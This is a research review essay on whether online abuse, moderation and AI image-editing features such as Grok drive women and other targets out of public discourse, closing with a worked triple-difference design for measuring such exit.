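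| Language edition | Editors who received a toxic comment | Active days lost per editor |
|---|---|---|
| English | 36,332 | 1.21 |
| German | 10,346 | 0.55 |
| French | 2,239 | 1.85 |
| Spanish | 2,446 | 0.56 |
| Italian | 3,567 | 0.34 |
| Russian | 1,134 | 1.22 |

All six losses are statistically significant. Smirnov and colleagues summarise them as 0.5 to 2 days, although the Italian figure is below that range. They also warn against ranking the languages, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in each.

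An average loss of about one day in 100 can hide large losses among a few editors. If editors are normally active on 30 days out of 100, and 4% of them quit immediately while the rest carry on as before, the average loss is 1.2 days. When the researchers plotted the activity of 50 randomly chosen editors who had received a single toxic comment, some seemed unaffected, some took a break and some never came back.

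### Choosing editors to compare

Choosing comparison editors at random would have given a misleading result. People who edit a lot have more chances to annoy someone, so the editors who receive toxic comments are more active than most. If each edit has the same small chance p of provoking a toxic comment, an editor who makes N edits has this chance of receiving at least one:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each edit has a one in a thousand chance of drawing a toxic comment, someone with 10 edits has about a 1% chance of receiving at least one, and someone with 1,000 edits has a 63% chance. Smirnov and colleagues drew their comparison editors from people who had never received a toxic comment, and used this formula to make more active editors more likely to be picked. In the 100 days before the toxic comment, the comparison group had the same average activity as the group that received one.

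Comments often respond to something an editor has just done, so editors tend to be unusually active around the time they receive one. Their activity would then fall back to normal even if the comment had no effect. Measuring the comparison group from an ordinary comment means that both groups start from this peak, so subtracting one group's change from the other's should remove most of the fall.

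But the study matched editors only for activity. An editor who receives a toxic comment is more likely to be in the middle of a dispute, and the dispute itself may make her edit less. Suppose a dispute costs an editor 3 active days whether or not anyone is rude to her. If half of the editors with toxic comments were in a dispute, but only a tenth of the comparison editors were, the study would find a loss of 1.2 days even if the comments had no effect. An administrator might also block someone after an argument, and in the activity data a blocked editor looks the same as one who has given up.

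Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider conflict could lead to both a toxic comment and a drop in an editor's activity, so their title says only that toxic comments "are associated with" reduced activity. They also point out that editors themselves blame harassment. In a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians, 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while and 5% said they had stopped altogether. This makes it more plausible that toxic comments drive some people away, but respondents chose to take part, and the survey can't show how much of the measured loss the comments caused.

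The losses were also larger for comments with higher toxicity scores. This would be expected if the comments caused the losses, but fiercer disputes probably produce ruder comments too. Classifier errors are less of a concern because, in simulations, mislabelled comments generally made the estimated loss too small by putting some people in the wrong group.

### Newcomers

Most people who try editing Wikipedia soon stop, even without toxic comments. In the English edition, 47% leave after their first edit, but only 0.7% of those who reach their hundredth edit leave then. Smirnov and colleagues therefore compared editors who had made the same number of edits, from one to a hundred. In all six language editions studied, editors were more likely to leave after an edit that drew a toxic comment than after other edits.

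Newcomers who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue. If 53 out of 100 newcomers would normally continue, only about 29 would after a toxic comment. Here too, the comments may not have caused newcomers to leave. This caution perhaps applies more strongly here, since a vandal's first edit is likely to attract abuse and he may not have planned a second.

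This is the closest any of these records comes to showing deterred entry, but the newcomers had already entered, if only just, by making an edit. Someone who read the insults on another editor's page and never made an account would not appear in the data.

The researchers also simulated giving every newcomer a toxic comment after each of their first two edits, and the number of active editors fell substantially. A chatbot could carry out such an attack cheaply, since it would need to write only two insults per newcomer. However, the researchers took the higher rates of leaving from the real data and assumed that toxic comments would cause them in all newcomers. If disputes or vandalism explain part of those rates, the simulated damage is too high.

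### Legislators who kept running

Politicians' careers are easier to follow than editors' because election officials keep public lists of candidates. Jarman used these lists to study lower-house members of US state legislatures, who rarely have staff to screen abuse.

Jarman assembled two collections of tweets. The first contains over three million tweets received by 3,399 legislators between October 2015 and July 2018. The second contains about 14 million tweets up to 2023 for a smaller group of 1,247 politicians, and Jarman also recorded what each of them did at the end of each term. AI models labelled whether each tweet was hostile and whether it was gendered, and human coders checked a selection. "Hostile" tweets included dismissive remarks and calls for someone to resign, as well as threats.

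In the larger group, men and women received similar levels of general hostility, but women received about twice as much gendered hostility. Among the most visible legislators, about a quarter of the hostile tweets to women were about their gender, compared with 15% of those to men. In the smaller group, women also received about one and a half times as much general hostility as men.

Jarman then measured the hostility each politician received in the six months before the deadline for entering the next election. Politicians could run for the same seat, run for another office or not run at all, and Jarman counted the last as leaving. Women were less likely than men to leave as hostility increased.

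That is the opposite of what the surveys of politicians would lead one to expect, but the result is narrower than it sounds. Jarman's main model compares leaving with each of the two alternatives:

- **Running for another office.** Men who received more hostility were more likely to leave than to do this. For women, the relationship was reversed. The difference between the sexes was statistically significant for both general and gendered hostility.
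- **Running for the same seat.** The difference between the sexes was not significant for either kind of hostility, and the margins of error were huge.

The clearest finding is therefore about women who sought a different job in politics, a choice that made up only about one in ten of women's decisions. Jarman also finds women less likely to leave when using a simpler model that combines the two kinds of campaign.

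Hostility may not have led these women to seek another office. A legislator who is preparing to run for Congress gives more speeches and makes more enemies, so her plans could have led to the abuse rather than the other way round. Jarman adjusts for fundraising and for how often people mentioned each politician on Twitter, which should remove some of this problem but probably not all.

### Numbers that don't add up

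Some of Jarman's totals are inconsistent. The study reports careers for 1,247 politicians but describes them as 370 women and 913 men, which makes 1,283. It counts 756 decisions by women to seek re-election, 207 to leave and 108 to run for another office. By those counts women left 19.3% of the time, but the study reports 20.8%. The reported figure for men, 24.2%, matches its counts.

The study also refers to four election cycles, but its analysis of careers starts in 2018, so it covers only three in most states. It includes only legislators whose first names begin with A to I, because Twitter cut off researchers' access while Jarman was working through an alphabetical list. This gap is less serious than it sounds, because first names have little to do with resilience and Jarman found no notable differences in gender, party or race between the legislators in the collection and those it missed.

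None of these slips would obviously reverse the result. An extra 36 people is about 3% of the sample, and women left less often than men in both sets of percentages. But Jarman should correct the figures before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

### Resilience or earlier selection

Jarman's result fits the selection hypothesis, in which less thick-skinned women never ran for office. Women might also become resilient after being elected, for example by learning to ignore abuse or handing their accounts to someone else.

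The career data can't separate the two explanations, because everyone in the sample already held office in 2017.

Neither explanation means that the women were unharmed or spoke freely. Jarman recorded whether they ran for office, so a woman who still ran but stopped holding public meetings or avoided certain subjects would appear in the data as someone who stayed. Jarman also cites a survey in which women state legislators who had been targets of abuse reported being more reluctant to do interviews and hold public events.

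### When the moderators step in

Reducing abuse should help keep its targets in public discourse, but moderation could drive out other people, such as users who lose their favourite forum. Researchers were able to check this on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic-based forums. On June 29, 2020, Reddit banned hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums at once, but did not suspend their users.

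Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, drew on more than 2.1 billion comments from that year. They identified about 189,000 people who had commented in the closed forums between January and March, and compared changes in their behaviour with changes in other users' behaviour over the same period. The most active users of the closed forums left 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit after the ban. The increase lasted, and came from both forums they already used and new ones.

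Affected users also used about 20% fewer slurs outside the closed forums. This drop came from right-wing users posting fewer homophobic, transphobic and antisemitic comments, whereas the rise in comments came from former users of left-wing forums.

Slur use fell about as much among people who had barely used the closed forums as among those who had used them heavily. If losing a forum had caused the drop, heavy users would probably have changed more. Reddit's new rules applied to the whole site from the day the forums closed, so some users may have been reacting to the rules.

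A 10% increase elsewhere is also compatible with a fall in total comments. Suppose someone left 100 comments a month, 40 of them in a forum that Reddit then closed. If her other 60 comments rise by 10%, she now leaves 66, about a third fewer than before. Di Lizia and Shevchenko excluded comments in the closed forums because those would fall to zero whatever people did. Their result is good evidence that the most active users didn't leave Reddit in protest, but weaker evidence that moderation doesn't reduce a site's total activity.

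They found no significant effect on other users either. However, this average could miss even a large increase in speech among the people whom the closed forums had attacked, because they are a small share of everyone else on Reddit.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) fines social media companies that fail to remove hateful posts. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that posts became less hateful after the law and that use of the moderated platforms went up. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell more in places with greater exposure to far-right social media, by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure. Attitudes towards refugees didn't change, and the researchers attribute part of the fall to attackers finding it harder to coordinate.

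Both studies are evidence against the idea that moderation drives users off a platform, at least when it targets hate. Neither shows that targets of abuse came back. The extra use in Germany could have come from refugees who felt safer, or from people who had never received abuse and found the sites more pleasant. To tell these apart, researchers would have to track targeted groups separately. Randomised studies of moderation could also help, because they don't depend on when a company or government acts.

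### Leaving a site without going quiet

A record of behaviour in one place can make people seem to have gone silent when they have moved elsewhere. Reddit users moved to other forums, and some of the legislators Jarman studied ran for other offices. Penney couldn't tell whether people who stopped reading about dirty bombs on Wikipedia were reading about them somewhere else.

This is a particular problem in studies of departures from X. A woman who leaves X after an attack may keep posting on Bluesky, a rival network, or start a newsletter. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 women whom Grok's users targeted and 1,000 similar women who were not targeted. Over the next six months, 300 of the first group and 200 of the second stop posting on X. Judged by posts on X alone, being targeted seems to have driven out 100 women. But if 180 of the 300 and 150 of the 200 still post elsewhere, only 120 and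 50 have stopped posting altogether, a difference of 70.

Women who move to another site can still lose much of their audience. If the invented reporter had 40,000 followers on X and 2,000 of them follow her to a new site, she can write what she wrote before and reach a twentieth of the audience. A count of her posts would show no change, so researchers should record how many people she reaches as well as whether she is still writing.

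The length of a conversation is a similarly weak sign of its health. Eight people could write 200 replies to one another after everyone else has left, while a calmer thread might have 60 replies from 40 people. The Twitter study's finding that toxic conversations had larger reply trees therefore does not show that abuse gets more people talking. A researcher interested in exit would count the people in each thread and check whether the person under attack was still taking part.

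## What experiments show

A Wikipedia editor who receives a toxic comment and then edits less may be reacting to the comment or to the argument that led to it. An experiment can separate these explanations. If researchers assign a treatment by coin toss, people in the middle of an argument are equally likely to end up in either group. Any later difference between the groups comes from the treatment or from chance.

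No ethics board would let researchers choose at random which reporter a mob attacks, so they have randomised things close to an attack, such as whether anyone reports the abuse or what people hear about threats to politicians.

### Reporting hateful tweets

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, collected 6,000 tweets, each by a different author, over two months. About 98% contained slurs about disability and the rest denied the Holocaust. Most other slurs were unsuitable because minorities have reclaimed them, which produced many false positives in a pilot study.

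The day after each tweet appeared, Jiménez-Durán either reported it to Twitter for hateful conduct or left it alone, choosing at random. About 86% of the tweets replied to or quoted another user, so it was possible to follow the people on the receiving end as well as the authors. Over the next three weeks:

- Twitter removed about 3.5% of the reported tweets and 2.1% of the others.
- The authors carried on much as before. Their estimated time on Twitter rose by 7.5% and the hateful share of their tweets fell by 1.8%, but neither change was statistically significant.
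- The people they had replied to spent 10% more time on Twitter if the tweet was reported, or about 10 minutes a week. The increase was 13.4% when human readers judged that the tweet attacked the person, as opposed to teasing a friend.

This is direct evidence that acting on abuse can make its targets more active, and it suggests a commercial reason to act. Jiménez-Durán explains in ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) that a company should moderate most when the people who benefit become much more active and the people it penalises don't cut back much.

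The size of the effect is hard to explain, though. Reporting 3,000 tweets led Twitter to remove only about 42 more than it otherwise would have. If those removals produced the whole effect, each target involved would have had to spend an extra 12 hours a week on Twitter. Twitter also said it had found violations by another 6.6% of the reported authors, but outsiders could see no penalty. It may have locked their accounts for a while. If these cases are counted, about 8% of reports led to some action, and each target involved would still have had to more than double their time on the site.

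Jiménez-Durán thinks the 6.6% is too low, because Twitter doesn't always tell people what it did about a report. The result also held without the outliers, so it isn't due to a few very heavy users. Even so, the true effect is probably smaller than 10%. An average also doesn't show whether anyone stayed who would otherwise have left.

### Supporting activists in public and in private

Support from other people might also keep a target talking, even if the platform does nothing. *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings* (Ferrali and Larreguy, 2024) analyses an experiment that a campaign group ran on Twitter. The group and the country are unnamed to protect the group from reprisals. Courts there have jailed people for up to four years for posts against the regime.

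The group began with 12 well-known targets and 4 well-known harassers, then traced whom else the harassers had attacked and who else had attacked the targets. It counted a reply as harassment if Perspective API scored it above 0.9 and a human reader agreed that it broke Twitter's rules. The analysis covers 1,020 targets, including 427 for whom the group did nothing. For the others, it reported the latest abusive post to Twitter and told the target that they were "not alone". It sent this message privately to 97 of them and posted it publicly under the abuse for the other 496.

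Twitter replied that the posts weren't harassment, and every harasser stayed active and sent about as many abusive posts as before. The experiment therefore shows what support does when the abuse continues. Changes in the table are relative to targets who got no message, and SD stands for standard deviations. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the messages had no effect.

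| Outcome | Private support | Public support | p-value for private versus public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's overall activity | +0.09 SD (p = 0.11) | −0.06 SD (p = 0.12) | 0.05 |
| Target's posts | +19% (p = 0.13) | −13% (p = 0.15) | 0.09 |
| Target's replies to others | +25% (p = 0.08) | −13% (p = 0.15) | 0.04 |
| Followers' engagement with the target | +0.05 SD (p = 0.16) | −0.06 SD (p = 0.03) | 0.06 |

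Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and neither change in overall activity is. The p-value of 0.11 for private support comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect an increase. A two-sided test, like the one for public support, would give a higher value of about 0.2. The p-value for the difference between private and public support is right on the threshold.

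Ferrali and Larreguy nevertheless state flatly in their abstract that public support reduced activity and private support increased it. A safer reading is that private support probably worked better than public, but either might have had no effect. Neither had a detectable effect on whether targets kept their accounts active, which is the outcome closest to exit.

The evidence about followers is somewhat stronger. After a public message, a target's posts got 26% fewer replies, 25% fewer likes and 40% fewer views. A target could therefore keep posting and still lose much of her audience.

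Ferrali and Larreguy think the followers feared the harassers would turn on them next. They point out that targets cut back on posting mainly in the first third of the roughly seven weeks, while their followers stayed away for longer. If the followers were only reacting to fewer posts, they should have come back when the targets did. But nobody asked the followers why they had stopped replying. If fear was the reason, this would be a case of bystanders going quiet, though the drop in engagement shrank over time and was no longer significant in the last third.

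Fear of the regime could explain why public support did less good here than reporting did in Jiménez-Durán's experiment. Weak enforcement could also explain it, because Twitter acted on some of Jiménez-Durán's reports but on none of the campaign group's, and a target whose attacker goes unpunished has less reason to feel safe in any country. Repeating the experiment in a democracy with equally weak enforcement would help to separate the two explanations.

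### Hiding abuse from ordinary readers

If toxic posts drive people away, people who see fewer of them should stay longer. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 742 people who installed a desktop browser extension. For two weeks, the extension recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, without telling them, it hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3 from a randomly chosen group. This removed about 7% of the posts and comments that group would have seen.

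These people used the sites less. An index of engagement, which combined measures such as time spent, posts written and adverts clicked, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, including Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

The result looks fairly solid. Only 10.6% of participants dropped out during the six weeks, at similar rates in both groups. On Twitter, where the researchers could check, participants also posted less from the mobile app, which suggests they hadn't just switched to their phones there. However, people who let researchers record their browsing may not be typical, and an effect of 0.054 standard deviations is small.

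Acting on abuse made people more active in one experiment and less active in another, which may be because the abuse had different targets. Jiménez-Durán measured people who had received a hateful reply, whereas most of what the extension hid was presumably aimed at someone else. Readers may find other people's fights interesting. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments.

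Suppose a site with 10,000 ordinary readers and 100 targets of abuse starts hiding the abuse and penalising the people who post it. Each ordinary reader then spends 1.3 minutes a day less on the site, as on Facebook, and each target spends 10 minutes a week more, as on Twitter. The readers' time falls by 13,000 minutes a day and the targets' time rises by about 140, so total time drops by almost 12,900. A company that tracked only the total would conclude that moderation was driving people away, even though every target was spending more time on the site.

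The treatments also differed. The extension hid abuse only on the screen of the person who installed it, so a target using it would know that everyone else could still read the insults. Reporting a post to Twitter could get it removed for everyone.

Total engagement isn't a good measure of whether ordinary readers are better off, because someone may hate seeing a cruel post and still read the comments under it. The survey experiment gave suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones. They didn't want more money to read posts that merely contained swearing, and some of their answers suggest that they found the swearing entertaining. A single toxicity score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of post.

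When the extension hid toxic text, the average toxicity of what participants wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This fits Penney's theory of conformity, which predicts that people who stay in an abusive group will start to talk like its members. Participants may also have been less toxic simply because they saw fewer insults to answer.

### Women on German candidate lists

Everyone in these three experiments was already on social media. Candidate lists are a better place to look for deterred entry.

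*Does political violence undermine descriptive representation?* (Alizade, Ellger and colleagues, 2026) compared police records of politically motivated crimes with 4,886 party lists for local elections in 2,079 German municipalities. It tested whether the share of women on the lists fell where there had been crimes against politicians or parties in the previous 12 months. Local parties are usually short of candidates, and 68% of the lists had empty places, so a woman who wanted to stand often could.

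The share of women on candidate lists fell by about 1.7 percentage points in places with at least one political crime, which could be as minor as a damaged poster. But more crimes didn't lead to a bigger fall. Attacks on politicians, including severe ones, had no negative effect, and most of the estimates were slightly positive. If fear of violence were keeping women off the lists, severe attacks should have reduced their share more than damaged posters did.

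This part of the study wasn't randomised, and it measures only the share of candidates who are women, so it would miss attacks that put off men and women at the same rate. Suppose 60 men and 20 women in a town would normally stand for office, and attacks put off a quarter of each. That leaves 45 men and 15 women, which is 20 fewer candidates, but women are still 25% of the total. The records are good evidence that attacks don't put off women more than men, but they don't show that attacks put nobody off.

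Alizade and colleagues also ran survey experiments with 3,590 people in Germany. Everyone read about the work of local politicians. A randomly chosen group also read that crimes against politicians were increasing and saw a graph of the trend. The researchers then asked how willing people were to stand for the local council or get involved in local politics. In two of the three surveys, people could also click to learn how to become a candidate, which is slightly closer to real behaviour than stating an intention.

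The main analysis covers people with a strong interest in politics. Reading about the crimes made both men and women think that standing for office was riskier, but it didn't make women less willing to stand or to get involved. If anything, it made men less willing to get involved.

Women with little interest in politics may have reacted differently. In the one survey that included them, the information seemed to make them less willing to take part, although the difference from more interested women was significant only at the looser 10% level. This fits the selection hypothesis, since a study of likely candidates would leave out the women most easily put off.

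Reading about crimes against other people is much milder than being a victim. Alizade and colleagues cite earlier research finding that women politicians who had been attacked were less likely to run again. Jarman's records of American legislators suggest the opposite, but they cover hostile tweets, most of which were probably less frightening than a physical attack.

### Telling people the real risk

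Another way to test the effect of fear is to reduce it. In *Threats of Violence and Political Ambition* (Bondeli, 2024), 4,582 Americans guessed how many out of 10 local politicians had received death threats against themselves or their families. The average guess was just under 4, while the best available figure, from a survey of mayors, is about 2. More than three-quarters of people guessed too high, and women guessed higher than men by 0.84 on average. Jiménez-Durán found an even larger error in a survey of American Twitter users, whose median guess was that 33% of tweets were hateful, when the real figure was below 1%.

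Bondeli then showed a randomly chosen group a video giving the figure of 2 in 10. For someone who had guessed 4, the video should halve p, the chance of an attack in the decision rule. If fear of threats were the main reason people stayed out of politics, many of them should have become more interested in running.

Among people who had guessed too high, the video barely raised interest in running, by about 0.02 on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval roughly −0.01 to 0.04). Most people had little interest in running to begin with, and other concerns seemed to matter more. About 63% said that money and loss of privacy were very or extremely important reasons not to run, compared with 49% for safety. But privacy and safety overlap, because some people feared that a public role would expose their families to attack.

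The video had a much clearer effect on whether people would support a friend who wanted to run. The groups differed by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.05, and the difference was nearly twice as large when the imagined friend was a woman.

Support fell in both groups between the first and second time people answered, by 0.16 without the video and 0.02 with it. The video therefore mostly prevented a fall, though Bondeli describes the effect as an increase in support. Thinking about death threats for a few minutes may have made people less willing to encourage a friend, but Bondeli didn't randomise that part, and people may simply answer differently the second time.

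### Watching a politician being abused

Three experiments are closer to what a bystander sees online, because they showed people abuse of politicians or a politician's account of it.

In *Exposure to Online Abuse of Politicians Does Not Scare Citizens Away*, Pedersen, Thau and Petersen (2025) divided 2,000 Danes into three groups. One group saw no messages, another saw three mildly critical messages to politicians, and the last saw three abusive ones. The messages were real, and one of the abusive ones read, "If you don't shut your mouth we will come and close it for you". People rated the abusive messages 0.7 out of 10 for acceptability and the critical ones 7.9.

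The researchers then asked participants how likely they were to take part in 12 kinds of political activity, from voting to running for office. Seeing abuse didn't significantly reduce the stated likelihood for any of them, among men or women. For four activities, people who had seen abuse said they were *more* likely to take part, but the researchers treat this as tentative because they hadn't planned to test each activity separately.

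With about 667 people in each group, the experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a fall of 0.05, which might still matter across a country. An 80% chance of detecting a fall that small would require about 6,300 people in each group. Earlier research doesn't settle whether such a small effect exists. Pedersen and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 19 studies of rudeness in politics, which found a small and statistically insignificant effect on participation, but those studies averaged only 277 participants.

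Vrielink and van der Pas (2024), in *Part of the Job?*, showed British people abusive or sexist tweets sent to politicians and asked about their own interest in political office. They found that people were "generally not easily deterred", but that sexist comments did discourage women.

Experiments like these may miss deterrence because most people never wanted to be politicians. *Why women don't aspire to run for office* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of people in a Danish sample had no political ambition at all. Abuse can't lower their ambition any further. If it put off a tenth of the others, the share with any ambition would drop by only about 4 percentage points. This can't fully explain Pedersen and colleagues' result, though, because most people vote and many discuss politics, so answers about those activities had plenty of room to fall.

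Nielsen asked 3,224 Danes how they would advise a friend who was thinking of running for office. Some had first read a news article in which a politician spoke about receiving online abuse. Women who read it were 6.6 percentage points more likely than other women to advise the friend against running, while men who read it were no more likely than other men to do so. One man advised the friend to "ignore everyone who's sending hate messages".

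Reading the article also made women 6.4 points more likely to mention online harassment in their advice, and men 3.4 points more likely. This is weaker evidence of deterrence, because people who have just read about harassment are bound to have it in mind. The article had no clear effect on how appealing women found the job of a local councillor. Nielsen suggests women may expect the abuse to be worst during the campaign, or expect politicians to get help with it once in office.

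A shift of 6.6 points could still affect who runs. If three women each asked five female friends for advice, and all 15 friends had read the article, about one more of them would give a discouraging answer. Together with Bondeli's result, this suggests that fear may keep people out of politics partly through their friends. Asking people only about their own ambition would miss this effect.

Nielsen's findings on sexist abuse differ from those of Vrielink and van der Pas. Nielsen varied whether the messages in the article were sexualised and gendered, and found that readers rated such messages about 6 percentage points more severe but weren't put off any more by them. The University of Copenhagen's *Toxic behaviour in the political debate has hidden costs for women* (2024) describes a related experiment in four countries, where people judged toxic messages more serious when the target was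 a woman. Ratings of a message's severity may therefore be a poor guide to whether it drives anyone away. The form in which people see the abuse could matter too, since Nielsen's readers saw a politician speaking out, while the British participants saw the comments themselves.

### Three messages and three weeks

Participants in Pedersen and colleagues' experiment saw three hostile messages, all addressed to someone else, whereas the invented reporter received thousands over three weeks. If people go silent when hostility reaches a tipping point, a treatment this small will affect only those who were already close to theirs.

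Participants had also seen abuse before. Pedersen and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of Danish Facebook users said they had seen hateful comments aimed at someone else. Van Dijk and van Lit, in *What political violence does to citizens*, suggest that this earlier exposure is one reason so many experiments find no effect. No group is unaware of the abuse, so researchers are comparing people who have seen a lot of it with people who have seen slightly more. Van Dijk and van Lit acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this explanation.

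They also suggest that opposite reactions could cancel out. In their own research, people became more willing to campaign, donate or protest after reading about violence against a politician from their preferred party. If fear silences 10 people out of 100 and anger brings in another 10, average participation stays the same even though different people are taking part. The newcomers may be angrier or less vulnerable than the people they replace. An average effect of zero is therefore possible even when many people have been driven out.

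Most of the survey experiments also measure intentions. Hardly any researchers follow participants to see who later runs for office. Only 28 people in Bondeli's survey, or 0.6%, had ever run. Even if abuse cut that rate in half, researchers would need about 7,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and they might have to wait years for the results.

Ethics limits what researchers can do about these problems. Bondeli could have told a random group that threats were more common than they really are, but decided it would be wrong to scare people out of politics with false information. Everyone received the same true figure, though some received it only at the end. As a result, 3,499 people learned that the risk was lower than they had thought, and only about 445 learned that it was higher. The experiment therefore provides its weakest evidence on what people do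 when the danger grows, which is the question that matters most here.

Experiments that remove abuse avoid this problem, but the effect of removing abuse can differ from the effect of receiving it. Suppose abusive posts make 10 out of 100 people delete their Twitter accounts, and Twitter removes the posts a week later. The removal may not bring those 10 back, because they are no longer there to notice it. An experiment that began after they left would show that removing abuse had no effect on exit, even though abuse had caused all 10 people to leave.

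None of these eight studies used AI-generated abuse or deepfakes as the treatment. Researchers could safely show people AI-written insults to an invented politician, but they would learn little about what AI changes, because a single insult reads much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. They would have to send someone thousands of abusive messages to test the effect of volume, and make a fake nude of a participant to test its effect on the target. Participants who agreed to the fake nude would probably be those least likely to be frightened by it.

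## How to measure exit caused by an AI system

Researchers can compare countries where an AI feature that makes fake nudes is available with countries where it isn't, since companies often release a feature in some countries before others and governments sometimes block one. If more women stop posting where the feature is available, it may have driven some of them out. Researchers can't test this with an experiment because they would have to make fake nudes of randomly chosen women.

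### Decisions to make before the launch

Suppose a social network is about to let users edit other people's photos with AI, as X did with Grok. A researcher who wants to know whether this drives women out of public discourse has to choose a group, a venue, a behaviour, a time window and a comparison. She should publish these choices before she sees any results, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick the ones that give the answer she prefers.

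The group could be women who posted at least once in the year before the AI system's launch. The researcher should keep all of them in the group so that women who leave still count. The venue could be one network or several. Tracking one takes less work, but a woman who moves to a rival network will look as if she has stopped posting.

The behaviour is harder to choose, because people respond to the same threat in different ways. Women who fear fake nudes will probably stop posting photos before they stop posting altogether, and even fewer will close their accounts. The researcher could record all of these, as well as how often women write about the subjects that draw the most abuse, but she should name one as the main outcome. If she tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the feature affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. She should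 also count new entrants separately, such as the number of women who post for the first time each month, because they won't be on a list of past posters.

If the measurement window is short, a few days of hiding can look like exit, but over a longer window other events can affect the result. Seasonal changes in posting can also bias a before-and-after comparison. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared posting in 26 advice and 90 hobby communities before and after ChatGPT's launch. They used the same six calendar months a year apart, because using different months would have biased one of their comparisons by about 4%. They also found that communities drift further apart as the gap between the two periods grows, so collecting more years of data wouldn't have made their estimate more precise.

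The researcher also needs a comparison to interpret any change, such as a fall in women's posting. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They found it difficult to say how well Australia was doing on resilience to AI risks without an agreed standard or scores for other countries.

### The formula

A *difference in differences* compares the change in one place with the change in another:

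D = (after − before, where the feature is available) − (after − before, where it is blocked)

Smirnov and colleagues did the same subtraction for Wikipedia editors, with toxic and ordinary comments instead of two places. The researcher can then calculate D for men as well and subtract it, which gives a *triple difference*:

estimated effect on women = D for women − D for men

Suppose these are the shares of each group that posted in the month before the launch and in a later month:

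| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, feature available | 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| Women, feature blocked | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| Men, feature available | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| Men, feature blocked | 90% | 88% | −2 points |

D for women is −6 − (−2) = −4, and D for men is −2 − (−2) = 0. The estimated effect is −4 − 0 = −4 percentage points. In a group of 100,000 women, about 4,000 would have stopped posting because of the feature.

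Comparing women with men doesn't change the result here, but it would if something else had happened in only one of the places. Suppose the network also raised its prices where the feature was available, and this drove out an extra 1% of both sexes. Women there would fall to 83% and men to 87%. D would be −5 for women and −1 for men, so the triple difference would still be −4.

*Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) describes triple differences as a primary comparison minus a placebo comparison. An early example studied American states that required employers' health insurance to cover maternity care. It compared people who might have children with people who wouldn't, in states with and without the requirement.

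### When the estimate is wrong

Subtracting the men's result removes only what affects men and women equally. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) explains that a triple difference can remain biased if the two comparisons are biased for different reasons. This could happen if women in the country with the feature also faced a wave of harassment produced without AI. If that harassment drove out 1.5% of the women and none of the men, the feature's real effect would be −2.5 points, but the estimate would still be −4.

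One check is to repeat the calculation for dates before the feature existed, when the result should be about zero. Ibrahim and Zaki did this for 66 earlier dates. After ChatGPT's launch, posts to communities for idle curiosity, such as ones that identify strange objects, had fallen by 18.3% relative to hobby communities (p = 0.002). But these communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year relative to the same hobby communities, which accounts for the whole fall.

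Another problem is that images cross borders. A block in Malaysia stops people there from using the feature, but a man in Texas can still use it on a Malaysian woman's photo, and she can still see what he makes. Suppose such images drive out 1% of the women in the blocked country. Without them, 89% would still have been posting, so the true effect of the feature is −6 − (−1) = −5 points, and the estimate of −4 understates it. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that the estimate moves towards zero when the comparison group suffers a milder version of the same effect.

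People in a blocked country also get around the block. After Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, Google searches there for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose on the first working day and returned to normal about three days later, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023).

Choosing a comparison country with a different language and few shared users would reduce contamination, but such a country may also have different trends. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the trade-off. Researchers who exclude every place that might have felt the effect have few good comparisons left, but excluding too few places biases the estimate. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, proposes estimating the spillover itself, for example by treating places near the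 border as a separate group.

The feature may affect men too. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a male reporter's tests, in which Grok removed his clothes in photos he had uploaded. If the feature drives out 1% of men, D for men is −1 and the triple difference shrinks to −3, although the effect on women is still −4. If instead an extra 1% of men keep posting because they enjoy the feature, the estimate becomes −5.

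*Three's a crowd* (De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi, 2026) found this problem in a study of tax credits for certain industries in a region of southern Italy. Employment rose by an estimated 6.8% in firms that could get the credits and by 3.8% in nearby firms that couldn't. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 3 percentage points, less than half the estimated effect on the firms that could get the credits. The simplest remedy is to publish D for women and D for men as well as the triple difference. Readers can then see whether men's behaviour changed and decide whether it makes sense to subtract that change.

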